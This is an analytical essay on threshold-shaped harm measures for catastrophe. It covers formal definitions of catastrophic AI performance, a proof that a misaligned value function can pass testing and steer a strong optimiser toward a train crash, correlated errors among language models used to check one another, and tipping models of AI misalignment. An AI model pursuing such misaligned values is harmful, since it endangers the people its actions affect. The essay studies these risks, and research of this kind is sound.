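Suppose 100 people each need one ration a day to survive, and only 99 rations arrive. If the group shares them equally, all 100 die. If 99 people get full rations, one person dies. The measure is a plain count of deaths in both cases, so the jump to 100 deaths comes from the body's needs and the rule for sharing. It also depends on everyone having the same needs. If needs were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 rations, deaths under equal sharing would rise steadily as the share shrank from 1.2 to 0.8.

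Rendall is more interested in a threshold for a good life. He thinks a person should choose seventy good years over seventy million years in a heated sweatshop with padded chairs and a radio. He concludes that lives above a level of sufficiency have lexical priority when everyone in each outcome fares equally well, so no number of lives below the level can outweigh one above it. A harm measure based on this view would include a penalty larger than any sum of lesser losses. To locate the level, Rendall cites James Griffin, who would set it where people lose the capacity to appreciate beauty, form deep relationships and accomplish something beyond staying alive. People could lose these capacities gradually and at different times, so Griffin's proposal does not imply a precise line.

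The priority does not always hold. Rendall imagines a world containing only Robinson, who has a good life, and then adds a million sweatshop workers whose lives are barely worth living. If Robinson joins them at work, everyone can have heating, a padded chair and a radio. Rendall thinks the million small improvements now outweigh the loss of Robinson's good life, because the workers exist and have claims. A measure with an unlimited penalty for each life that falls below sufficiency would rule out the change. Someone who accepts a threshold within a single life may therefore reject it in a total over many lives.

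### Two kinds of future, or many

Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. As a harm measure, it would classify futures only by whether they contain such a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case in which this leads to a bad choice. A world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If the future without it is worth 100 points and extinction is worth zero, expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet someone following Maxipok would choose the government.

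The rule would be safer if likely futures were either nearly worthless or very good, with little in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any sufficiently good civilisation will eventually converge on something close to the best one. Another is that value has a ceiling, which the article illustrates with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a function that rises steeply from zero and then flattens out just below 1. If value is tanh(*w*), where *w* is total wellbeing, then a fall in wellbeing from 6 units to 3 removes about 0.5 per cent of the value, and a further fall from 3 to zero removes the other 99.5 per cent.

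Bounded value supports a threshold in the measure better than Parfit's comparison does. The same amount of wellbeing is worth about 200 times as much in the second fall as in the first, and the difference doesn't come from leaving out future lives. But the ceiling on value has to be low compared with the futures under discussion for this to work. If wellbeing falls from 0.6 units to 0.3 and then to zero, the two falls remove about 46 and 54 per cent of the value, and the measure is nearly a straight line.

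*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects both arguments for Dichotomy, along with a third, that the best uses of resources are vastly better than almost all others. A stable world dictatorship could be anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted. Different groups might divide the future's resources and use them well or badly. The article adds that Dichotomy is not robust to moral and empirical uncertainty. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, offers a weaker claim as an intuition, that most of the predictable, lasting departures from the best outcomes would leave worlds less than 10 per cent as good. If this is right, a yes-or-no verdict is a tolerable approximation, but it could fail if the forecast of which futures are likely changed.

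### A scale between two reference values

Two papers from 2026 formally define catastrophe for AI agents. Both definitions contain a number, *η* (eta), that someone has to choose.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from a gap in earlier theory, which usually compares an agent with the best possible one, even though an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. Some papers use the worst possible outcome instead, but that would represent a capable agent trying to cause harm. The usual worry is about an agent that causes destruction while pursuing some other goal.

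They propose two other reference values. Baseline value, *V*∅, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, *V*⊥, is the expected value of a random trajectory, or sequence of states of the world, that is independent of the designer's preferences. Among such trajectories, it uses the one with the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any *η* from 0 to 1, an agent's performance *V* is *η*-catastrophic if

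*V* ≤ *ηV*⊥ + (1 − *η*)*V*∅.

The definition makes sense only if baseline value is higher than orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be true in realistic cases because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves.

They explain the need for two reference values with a robot that knocks over a vase. The robot has done worse than the baseline, so its performance is detrimental, but nobody would call it catastrophic. Rearranging the formula shows how it handles the vase. Performance is *η*-catastrophic if

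(*V*∅ − *V*) / (*V*∅ − *V*⊥) ≥ *η*.

The left side is the share of the drop from baseline to orthogonal value that the agent has caused. In the paper's worked example, an agent moves around a grid with one location to seek and one to avoid. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state people have left the grid in and 3.7 from further improvements they would make. The orthogonal value is zero. If breaking a vase lowered the value by 0.1, the share would be about 1.3 per cent. With *η* = 0.5, performance becomes catastrophic when the value falls to 3.9, and with *η* = 0.9, when it falls to 0.78.

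This scale is linear and has no threshold until someone picks a value for *η*, which the paper leaves open. Greaves's definition has the same structure, but it uses extinction as the lower reference point and leaves open how much of the drop to require.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the full drop, at *η* = 1, would be catastrophic. Their example is the computer game Minecraft, where a random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain none of the city that a player had spent years building. By their count, a 12-symbol program can describe the uniform random distribution, and they think it very unlikely that any program that short could describe a world the player would value. They acknowledge that the argument is informal, and that one could construct a programming language in which the best city had the shortest description, though they regard such languages as pathological.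 They also concede that it isn't clear a designer would find the same drop catastrophic in the grid example. The formula therefore doesn't determine whether a full drop is a catastrophe, since that depends on how much people stood to lose.

The definition also applies to average performance. Suppose an agent in the grid world has a 90 per cent chance of achieving a value of 9 and a 10 per cent chance of reducing the value to zero. Its expected performance is 8.1, which is above the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic at any *η*. Someone worried about the 10 per cent chance would need to apply the scale to each outcome separately.

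### Catastrophe in the limit

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask what happens when a powerful agent pursues slightly wrong values. The function *f* gives the value humans assign to each state of the world, and *g* gives the value the agent assigns. An optimiser is any rule that, as its optimising power *k* increases, moves probability towards states the agent values more. When *k* is zero, it leaves the initial probabilities unchanged. As *k* grows without limit, it concentrates all the probability on states where *g* is at or near the top of its range.

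The agent's value function *g* is *η*-catastrophic for *f* if, for every initial distribution and every optimiser,

lim sup E[*f*] ≤ *η* as *k* → ∞.

E[*f*] is the expected human value, and "lim sup" is the highest level it keeps returning to, used because it may never settle. *η* is a level of human value at least equal to that of the worst state and below that of the best. If *η* equals the value of the worst state, *g* is simply catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues object that this *η* is not anchored to a reference value.

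Cross and colleagues then suppose that researchers test an agent before deployment. In a world with finitely many states, the agent passes if its values differ from human values in at most a fraction *β* of the states. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that if humans don't value all states equally and don't consider any state perfect (a value of 1), some catastrophic value function passes the test if and only if *β* is at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of states. To construct such a function, they copy the human values exactly, except that they give the worst state a value of 1. The copy has only one error, so it passes, but a strong enough optimiser with these values will steer for the worst state. If *β* is below 1/*N*, the test allows no errors, so only a perfect copy can pass.

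Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching. If both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one of the four states, so it passes any test with *β* of at least 1/4. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and the test would have to rule out an error in even one of them. A separate theorem is slightly more reassuring. If humans gave the straight route a perfect score of 1, a catastrophic agent would need to be wrong about two of the four states. Cross and colleagues caution that they have proved only that such value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

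The theorem doesn't describe how human value falls on the way to the limit. This is easy to calculate for the Boltzmann optimiser, one of the optimisers in the paper. It multiplies each state's initial probability by exp(*kg*), where *g* is the agent's value for that state, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If all four states start with equal probability, the railway example gives the following results.

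| Optimising power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Expected human value falls smoothly as power increases. The steepest drop, between powers of 4 and 5, is about 0.03 per unit of power, and the value never reaches zero at any finite power. Calling this agent catastrophic therefore describes only the limit as power grows without bound. If an official declared a catastrophe once expected value fell to 0.2, the declaration would come at a power of about 13. With a cut-off of 0.1, it would come at about 21. The curve doesn't change abruptly at either point.

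The smoothness depends on the optimiser. Cross and colleagues also allow one that moves all probability to the agent's favourite state as soon as its power exceeds zero, so expected human value drops from 0.5 to zero at once. Their definition covers both kinds of optimiser because it depends only on what happens in the limit. Which kind a real system would behave more like depends on the system, not on human values.

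A different sharp transition appears if the agent's error varies and its power stays fixed. Let *c* be the value that the agent assigns to a crash. In the limit, expected human value is 0.9 if *c* is slightly below 0.9, because the agent sends both trains straight, and zero if *c* is slightly above. With the Boltzmann optimiser at a power of 10, raising *c* from 0.89 to 0.91 lowers expected human value only from 0.49 to 0.44. At a power of 100 it falls from 0.66 to 0.24, and at 1,000 from 0.90 to almost zero. When power is high, the two middle states hardly matter, and expected human value is approximately

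0.9 / (1 + exp(*k*(*c* − 0.9))).

This is a falling S-curve with its threshold at *c* = 0.9 and steepness *k*. The human values stay the same throughout and set the amount that can be lost at 0.9. The agent's optimising power determines how suddenly a small error causes that loss.

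## The case from mechanism: systems that tip, spread or fail together

Systems with no goals can also turn a small change into a sudden loss, as the agent at the railway junction can. A lake can absorb fertiliser for years and then turn murky, a disease that was dying out can begin to spread, and a network with plenty of spare parts can collapse. A modeller who simply counts dead fish, infected people or failed networks can therefore see harm rise sharply even when the measure contains no threshold.

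The shape of the rise depends on the mechanism. In their simplest forms, tipping produces a true jump, contagion produces a kink, and the joint failure of many parts produces a steep but smooth rise.

### Tipping

Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, use one general equation to represent lakes, ice sheets and ocean currents. With its two shape constants set to 1, the equation is

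d*x*/d*t* = *r* + *x* − *x*³.

Here *x* is the state of the system, *r* is the driver, and d*x*/d*t* is the rate at which the state changes. For a lake, *r* could be the nutrients washing in and *x* the density of algae, each measured from an arbitrary zero. The term *x* is a feedback that pushes the state further in the direction it has already gone, and −*x*³ stops it from moving that way without limit. The system is at rest when *r*, *x* and −*x*³ add up to zero.

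| Driver *r* | Lower resting state | Middle state (unstable) | Upper resting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | none | none | 1.16 |

The middle state is unstable, so the slightest push sends the system towards the lower or upper state. As *r* increases, the lower and middle states approach each other. They meet at *x* = −0.58 when *r* reaches 0.385. Beyond that point neither exists, so a system that was in the lower state moves to the upper one, at 1.15. For the general equation, which has *ax* − *bx*³ in place of *x* − *x*³, Klose and colleagues give the critical value of *r* as 2√((*a*/3)³/*b*), which equals 0.385 when *a* and *b* are both 1.

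Suppose harm is *x* + 1, so that it is zero when the driver *r* is zero. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.38 adds 0.37 points of harm, and raising it by another 0.01 adds about 1.8. The harm measure is linear in *x*, so the whole jump comes from the system.

Undoing the damage takes much more than reversing the last step. If *r* falls back from 0.39 to 0.38, the system stays in the upper state, and it remains there even when *r* returns to zero. The upper state vanishes and the system falls back only when *r* drops below −0.385. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. At *r* = 0.3, for example, harm is 0.21 if the system has never tipped and 2.13 if it has. A threshold function that assigns one harm value to each value of *r* can't represent both.

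A small change in the driver can trigger the jump, but the jump itself can be slow. If *r* rises to 0.395 and stays there, a system that starts at *x* = −1 takes about 23 units of time to reach *x* = 1, and it spends most of that time near where the lower state used to be. If *r* exceeds the critical value by only 0.0001, the passage takes roughly ten times as long. If *r* is brought back to 0.3 before *x* has climbed past −0.34, the system returns to the lower state. Crossing the critical value therefore doesn't make the harm inevitable, and a measure that counts the full collapse at the moment of crossing would leave out the time left to act.

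A system can also tip before the driver reaches 0.385. At *r* = 0.3, a shock that raises *x* by 0.45 pushes it past the middle state, and at *r* = 0.38 a shock of 0.11 is enough. If shocks come at random, the chance of tipping in a given year rises gradually with *r*, and so does expected harm, as it did for the levee. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative AI risk, in which small harms weaken a society's resilience until it collapses under some shock, would fit this version of the mechanism.

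Some systems respond to the speed of change. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) gives an example in which the driver *λ* drifts upwards at a constant speed *v*:

d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *μ*.

Writing *y* for *x* + *λ* turns this into d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *μ* + *v*, which has resting states only if *v* is no greater than *μ*. If the driver moves more slowly than *μ*, a system that starts close enough to its stable resting state keeps pace with the driver, however high it goes. If the driver moves faster than *μ*, every starting point leads to a runaway. The system therefore has a threshold in the speed of *λ* but none in its level.

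### Several systems tipping together

Real tipping systems often affect one another. Klose and colleagues represent this by adding *d* times one system's state to the next system's equation. With *d* = 0.2, a first system just short of tipping has a state of −0.58, which raises the second system's critical value from 0.385 to 0.50. Once the first has tipped, its state of 1.15 lowers the second's critical value to about 0.15. A second system whose own driver is at 0.3 therefore stays safe until the first tips, and then tips too. A measure that adds up the harm from both systems includes both collapses at the same value of the first system's driver.

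They apply this reasoning to the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which might tip before either reaches the critical value it would have alone, and to chains of lakes in which the first lake to turn murky spoils the others. These are qualitative applications of a simplified model, so they show that a cascade is possible but not how likely it is. The strength of the coupling also matters, as does its sign, because with a negative *d* the first collapse makes the second less likely. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of the field, nevertheless concludes that interacting climate systems carry substantially more risk than analyzing each one alone would suggest.

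Without coupling, many sudden jumps can add up to a gradual rise. If 1,000 separate lakes have critical values spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, each increase of 0.01 in a shared driver across that range tips about 50 of them, and total harm rises steadily. Tipping in the parts is therefore a reason to expect a sharp transition in the total only if the parts have nearly the same critical value or if tipping in some causes others to tip.

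### Spread

The spread of an infectious disease has a threshold where the reproduction number, *R*, equals 1. *R* is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If *R* is below 1, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and the disease dies out. If *R* is above 1, the disease can spread through the population.

How many people it reaches follows from a short argument, which Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, sets out for a closed community where everyone mixes with everyone else. Let *z* be the share of people who have been infected by the end. To avoid infection, a person must escape everyone in that share, and the probability of doing so is exp(−*Rz*). But the share who escape is also 1 − *z*, so

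*z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*).

Zero always solves this equation, and it is the only solution when *R* is 1 or less. Above 1, there is also a positive solution, which grows from zero. Just past the threshold, *z* is roughly 2(*R* − 1), so about 2 per cent of people catch the disease at *R* = 1.01. The curve has a kink at *R* = 1, where its slope changes from zero to 2, but it does not jump.

| Reproduction number *R* | Share infected in a major outbreak | Chance that one case starts a major outbreak | Expected share infected |
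|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 19% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The third column accounts for chance, since the first patient may recover before infecting anyone. Britton shows that if infectious periods follow an exponential distribution, a single case sets off a major outbreak with probability 1 − 1/*R*. He simulated 10,000 epidemics at *R* = 1.5 in a community of 1,000 people. About 68 per cent died out early, most of the others infected roughly 583 people, and very few were of intermediate size.

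A histogram of those epidemics has two clusters, mild and severe, because of chance. This can look like strong evidence for a threshold, but both clusters occur at the same value of *R*, so they don't imply that harm leaps when *R* increases slightly. Averaging over chance makes the curve gentler. The last column, which is the product of the two before it, is approximately 2(*R* − 1)² near the threshold, so it starts out flat and the kink disappears.

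A larger initial outbreak also smooths the curve. If 1 per cent of the population is infected at the start, Britton's version of the equation gives final infected shares of about 7, 14 and 24 per cent at *R* = 0.9, 1 and 1.1. An official who saw only these figures would have no reason to treat *R* = 1 as a threshold.

For example, if a disease has *R* = 2 and the vaccine is perfect, vaccinating half the population brings the reproduction number down to 1 and prevents a major outbreak. At 45 per cent coverage, a major outbreak would infect about 10 per cent of the whole population, rising to 19 per cent at 40 per cent coverage and 27 per cent at 35 per cent. The 50 per cent target is a real threshold, but harm increases gradually as coverage falls below it.

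Contagion can still produce a true jump if people who catch a disease start passing it on only after repeated exposure has worn down their natural resistance, as Ponce and Thieme (2024) assume in *A Kermack–McKendrick type epidemic model with double threshold phenomenon*. Nobody else becomes infectious if the people infected at the start exert too little total pressure to overcome that resistance. If they exert just enough to overcome it and *R* is above 1, the epidemic sustains itself and its final size jumps. With *R* = 1.5 and a resistance of 0.2 in the model's units, the share of people infected rises abruptly from about 18 to 66 per cent.

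That jump depends on everyone having the same resistance. Resistance is a threshold within each person, like the personal thresholds in the model of institutions whose members join in harm under pressure. In Ponce and Thieme's example where resistance varies according to a gamma distribution, the jump occurs only if *R* exceeds 4.46. They offer the model as a possible explanation for the early course of Covid-19 in Switzerland, where infections were probably about ten times as common in Geneva and Ticino as in Zurich. Chance could also explain the contrast, as it does in Britton's simulations, so we can't tell from the Swiss figures alone which explanation is right.

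### Joint failure

Engineers build redundancy into systems so that the failure of a few parts does no harm. Suppose that a network has 100 parts and collapses if at least 30 of them fail. If each part fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of collapse is

Σ C(100, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(100 − *j*), summed from *j* = 30 to 100,

where C(100, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* parts out of 100. The result is about 1 per cent when *p* is 0.2, 54 per cent when *p* is 0.3 and 98.5 per cent when *p* is 0.4. A modest decline in the quality of each part takes the network from almost certain survival to almost certain collapse.

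The climb gets steeper as the number of parts grows. With 100 parts, the chance of collapse rises from 10 to 90 per cent as *p* goes from about 0.24 to 0.36. With 10,000 parts and collapse at 3,000 failures, the same rise happens between about 0.294 and 0.306. In a very large system the share of parts that fail is almost exactly *p*, so collapse depends almost entirely on whether *p* is above or below 0.3. The same reasoning applies to elections. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (2025) points out that the sharp threshold of majority rule follows from the weak law of large numbers, the theorem that averages of many independent trials are likely to be close to their expected value.

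*Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (Kalai and Mossel, 2010) describes a much more general class of systems with this property. It extends a standard result that covers any system with two outcomes in which a further failure never helps, the parts play interchangeable roles, and they fail independently. As the number of parts grows, the range of *p* over which collapse goes from very unlikely to very likely shrinks towards zero. Interchangeable roles matter because a network that depends entirely on one part collapses with probability *p* however many other parts it has, so its risk rises in a straight line as *p* increases.

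The assumption that parts fail independently is harder to defend, because parts of the same system often share a power supply, a manufacturer or a flaw. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience and risk assessments that common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems at nuclear plants and can defeat their redundancy. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (Mosleh, Coyne and colleagues, 2018), a report prepared for the commission, explains how to account for such failures when assessing the significance of an event.

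To see how a common cause affects the threshold, suppose that with probability *c* a shared condition makes all 100 parts either fail together or survive together, and that in this case they fail with probability *p*. Otherwise, they fail independently as before. The correlation between the failures of any two parts is then *c*, and the chance of collapse is *cp* plus (1 − *c*) times the chance under independence.

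| Correlation *c* | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001% | 1% | 54% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 5% | 49% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 11% | 42% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 16% | 35% | 52% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

Correlation between failures makes the transition more gradual, and at *c* = 1 it disappears. The curve flattens partly because collapse becomes more likely when each part's chance of failure is low. If that chance is 0.1, the probability of collapse is about one in 40 million when parts fail independently, but one in 50 when the correlation is 0.2. A modeller who assumes independence therefore makes the threshold look sharpest and greatly underestimates the danger below it.

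A single correlation figure doesn't determine the shape either. Suppose each part fails with probability 0.02 on half of all days and 0.38 on the other half, and that the parts fail independently of one another within any given day. The average failure rate and the correlation are both 0.2, as in one cell of the table, but the chance of collapse is now 48 per cent instead of 5. Torrado (2026) explains why in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*. She separates the reliability of such a system into its value under independence and a correction, positive or negative, for each pattern of dependence. Patterns that involve several parts at once can change reliability even when the relationship between every pair of parts stays the same.

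Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models make the same errors, which matters for any plan that has several models check one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures.

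Those percentages describe what happens after both models have failed, so they don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Some of the questions may have leaked into the training data, and a correlation between the sizes of forecasting errors isn't the same quantity as *c* in the table. Still, the results give little support for treating AI systems from different developers as independent parts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends measuring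 the models' behaviour instead.

### Perrier's critical parameter

Perrier applies the mathematics of tipping to catastrophe from AI. The model treats the state of an AI system, which might be its degree of misalignment, as a ball that rolls to the bottom of a dip in a landscape, or potential. A parameter *α* changes the landscape, and at a critical value *α*c the safe dip disappears. Because *α* varies at random, it has some chance of crossing the critical value. Perrier aims to link that chance to the tail of the damage distribution, which describes rare and extreme losses.

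Perrier, who posted the short paper in March 2025, assumes the critical point, the safe resting state below it, the distant state above it, the zero loss below it and a positive probability that *α* lands near it. Perrier acknowledges most of these assumptions and says that what the parameter represents is still a matter of debate. Candidates include computing power, data and the intensity of hostile attacks. The introduction mentions scaling laws, in which measures such as test loss follow power-law trends as models grow, but a power law is a smooth curve with no critical point.

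The working example doesn't quite satisfy the assumptions. Its landscape is *x*³ − *αx*, whose slope is 3*x*² − *α*, so the critical value of *α* is zero. When *α* is positive, the landscape has a dip at √(*α*/3). The safe state is supposed to be where *α* is negative, but there the slope is positive everywhere and the landscape has no dip. The tipping equation used for the lake would be a better example, because it has a resting state on both sides of its critical value and a jump between them.

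According to the paper's theorem, the chance of a loss greater than *y* equals the chance that *α* exceeds the critical value by at least some margin, which shrinks to zero as *y* grows. To prove this, Perrier assumes that the state becomes infinitely large as *α* comes down to the critical value. But in that case the largest losses occur closest to the critical value, so a loss above *y* corresponds to a narrow band just past it, not to everything beyond. As written, the theorem would leave a fixed chance of exceeding any loss, however large. Later in the same proof, Perrier describes a different system, in which the state grows from zero as a power of the distance past the critical value and the margin gets larger with *y*.

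Suppose that loss is infinite at the critical value of *α* and falls as one over the square root of the distance past it. If *α* has a positive probability density there, then for large *y* the chance of a loss above *y* is proportional to 1/*y*², so a loss ten times as large is only a hundred times as rare. This heavy tail comes from the mechanism and needs nothing from the distribution of *α* beyond that positive density. But the assumption also has the strange implication that barely crossing the critical value is far worse than going well past it.

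If loss grows from zero as the square root of the distance past the critical value, the chance of a loss above *y* equals the chance that *α* passes that value by more than *y*². Whether the tail is heavy therefore depends on the distribution of *α*. Suppose that each additional unit past the critical value is half as likely to be reached as the one before. If the system crosses that value, the chance of a loss above 3 is one in 512, and the chance of one above 6 is about one in 69 billion. Perrier acknowledges that different distributions of *α* produce different tails, and obtains the heavy tail by choosing a suitable distribution, with no contribution from the critical point.

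The lake model does have a weaker link between crossing and damage. Harm is at most 0.42 before the system tips and at least 2.15 once it has settled in the upper state. For a system that starts in the lower state and has time to settle, the chance of harm above any given level between 0.42 and 2.15, such as 1, therefore equals the chance that *r* exceeds 0.385. This is useful if the critical value is known, but it doesn't show how far harm could rise above 2.15.

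Other researchers have tried to derive a critical point from the workings of an AI system. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) studies a reduced model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text. A score measures which of two kinds of output the system currently favours. The score can drift as the model generates more text, and the output switches to the other kind when the score crosses zero. The analysis gives conditions for an immediate switch, a delayed switch or none. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) tested a formula of this type on several language models without adjusting it to any of them. In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or after a delay. Guessing would get about half right.

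This is a small test, and a chatbot that starts to produce undesirable text is far from a catastrophe. But unlike Perrier's model, it has a prediction that could have failed and a critical point that follows from a description of the system. It also shows how a gradual change can produce a sudden switch, since the score may drift only slightly while the text changes completely.

### What a modeller has to show

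A tipping equation is easy to write down, and researchers have overused this kind of mathematics before. Klose and colleagues recall that catastrophe theory, the source of the equation, was applied to many real systems soon after its introduction, then lost much of its influence as criticism of those applications grew. Suppose someone modelling AI catastrophe makes harm jump when capability reaches 7 on a ten-point scale, and cites tipping, contagion or joint failure as the reason. The mechanism supports that choice only if the system meets several conditions.

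To justify a jump by tipping, the modeller needs evidence that the feedback, the term *ax* in the general equation, is strong enough. If *a* is negative, the state responds smoothly to the driver and there is no critical value. If *a* is positive but small, there is a critical value, but the jump may be trivial. With *b* = 1, the jump has size √(3*a*), which is 1.73 when *a* is 1 but only 0.17 when *a* is 0.01. Showing that a system can tip therefore doesn't show that tipping would be catastrophic. The modeller also has to connect the critical value to capability, because a threshold in the speed of deployment or the size of a shock doesn't justify one at capability 7.

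A claim based on contagion has to explain why the final harm jumps, because the standard model gives only a kink, a sudden change in slope. A shared resistance that early cases must overcome, for example, would produce a jump if people or institutions don't differ too much in how well they resist. For joint failure, the modeller needs an estimate of how the parts fail together under the conditions that matter, because redundant safeguards that look independent in ordinary use may share a weakness that appears only under attack.

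Even when there is good evidence that a critical value exists, its location may be uncertain. If we know only that it lies between 5 and 9, the modeller should use a ramp over that range, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, rather than a step at 7.

Even if the modeller can show all this, the threshold belongs in the description of the system rather than in the measure of harm. In the lake model, harm jumps because *x* jumps, so a plain measure of *x* already includes the collapse. Adding a penalty at *r* = 0.385 would count the collapse twice, unless there is a separate moral reason to think it worse than the change in *x* implies. A threshold function is a reasonable shortcut when the model leaves out *x* and calculates harm directly from the driver. As with a penalty that stands in for lost future lives, its size should match what the model leaves out, about 1.7 points for the lake, and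 it should apply only to a system that has not yet tipped.

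## The objection that the choice of scale creates the jump

The lake in the tipping equation has a real gap in it, because it has no settled state between clear water and murky. Most of the sudden changes that people report in AI systems are only steep climbs on a graph, and the steepness of a climb depends on the scale of the vertical axis. This gives critics a general argument against sharp transitions:

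1. The jump disappears when someone measures the same facts differently.
2. Whatever disappears under a change of measure is not a feature of the world.
3. Therefore, the jump is an artefact.

The argument applies even to a widely used measure, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. It doesn't depend on anyone having chosen a penalty or the location of a threshold arbitrarily.

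### Rescaling a curve

Suppose that harm *h* rises in a straight line from 0 to 10, and that an analyst reports this number instead:

*g* = 10 / (1 + exp(−10(*h* − 5))).

Because *g* rises whenever *h* does, the two measures rank every pair of outcomes in the same order. But *g* is only 0.07 when *h* is 4.5, and it has reached 9.93 when *h* is 5.5. The straight line has become a near-step. Anyone who has the values of *g* can turn them back into a straight line with

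*h* = 5 + ln(*g* / (10 − *g*)) / 10.

This works only if the analyst kept enough decimal places. If *g* is rounded to one place, it is 0.0 for every harm up to 4.4, and the analyst cannot use any formula to distinguish a harm of 1 from a harm of 4.

An increasing rescaling can make a gap look small but can't close it, so the gap in the lake's harm remains on every such scale. Such a rescaling also can't turn a flat stretch into a slope, because equal values stay equal. The claim that a change of scale removes the jump is therefore true of steep, smooth climbs but only partly true of other shapes.

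### The dispute over emergent abilities

Around 2022, researchers began to describe some skills of language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "emergent" because small models seemed to lack them altogether and larger ones suddenly had them. If dangerous skills appeared this way, developers might get no warning.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned the argument about scale into a testable claim about these skills. They credit an earlier hint to the researchers who built BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and who had noticed that accuracy could jump while a model's underlying prediction error did not. Those researchers had also discussed whether the metric was partly responsible.

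A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Schaeffer and colleagues' illustration, the model's average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, following (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is a constant and *α* is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*).

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer, its accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is approximately *p*^*L*. If the grader counts wrong tokens, the expected count is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. The formula for accuracy assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, but say the approximation still resembles the published jumps.

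The same arithmetic made the 32-step network attack so sensitive to the success rate per step, *p*. The table shows a shorter task, with ten steps that must all succeed. The last column gives the length of task that a system completes half the time, using a formula that Fogelson and colleagues discuss, ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

| Success per step | Average steps right, out of ten | Chance that all ten are right | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
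|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 | 3.1 steps |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 | 6.6 steps |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 0.99 | 693 steps |

In a task of ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than one correct step on average, but it lifts the chance of a perfect run from about a third to about nine tenths. Someone who measured only the share of perfect runs might think the system had acquired a new ability.

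The accuracy formula also limits how much of the jump this explanation can account for. Raising *p* to the power *L* has the same effect as making the model smaller by a fixed factor. When model size is on a logarithmic axis, as it usually is in these graphs, the accuracy curve for long answers is therefore the single-token curve moved to the right, and it is no steeper. Its steepness depends on how fast the error falls. According to Fogelson and colleagues, a standard estimate is that halving the error takes about 90 times as much computing power. At that rate, a tenfold increase in computing power can raise accuracy by at most 13 percentage points, however long the answer. If a model family goes from almost no correct answers to almost all over a tenfold increase, its error on that task must be falling much faster than the estimate implies, so strict grading can't account for the whole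 jump.

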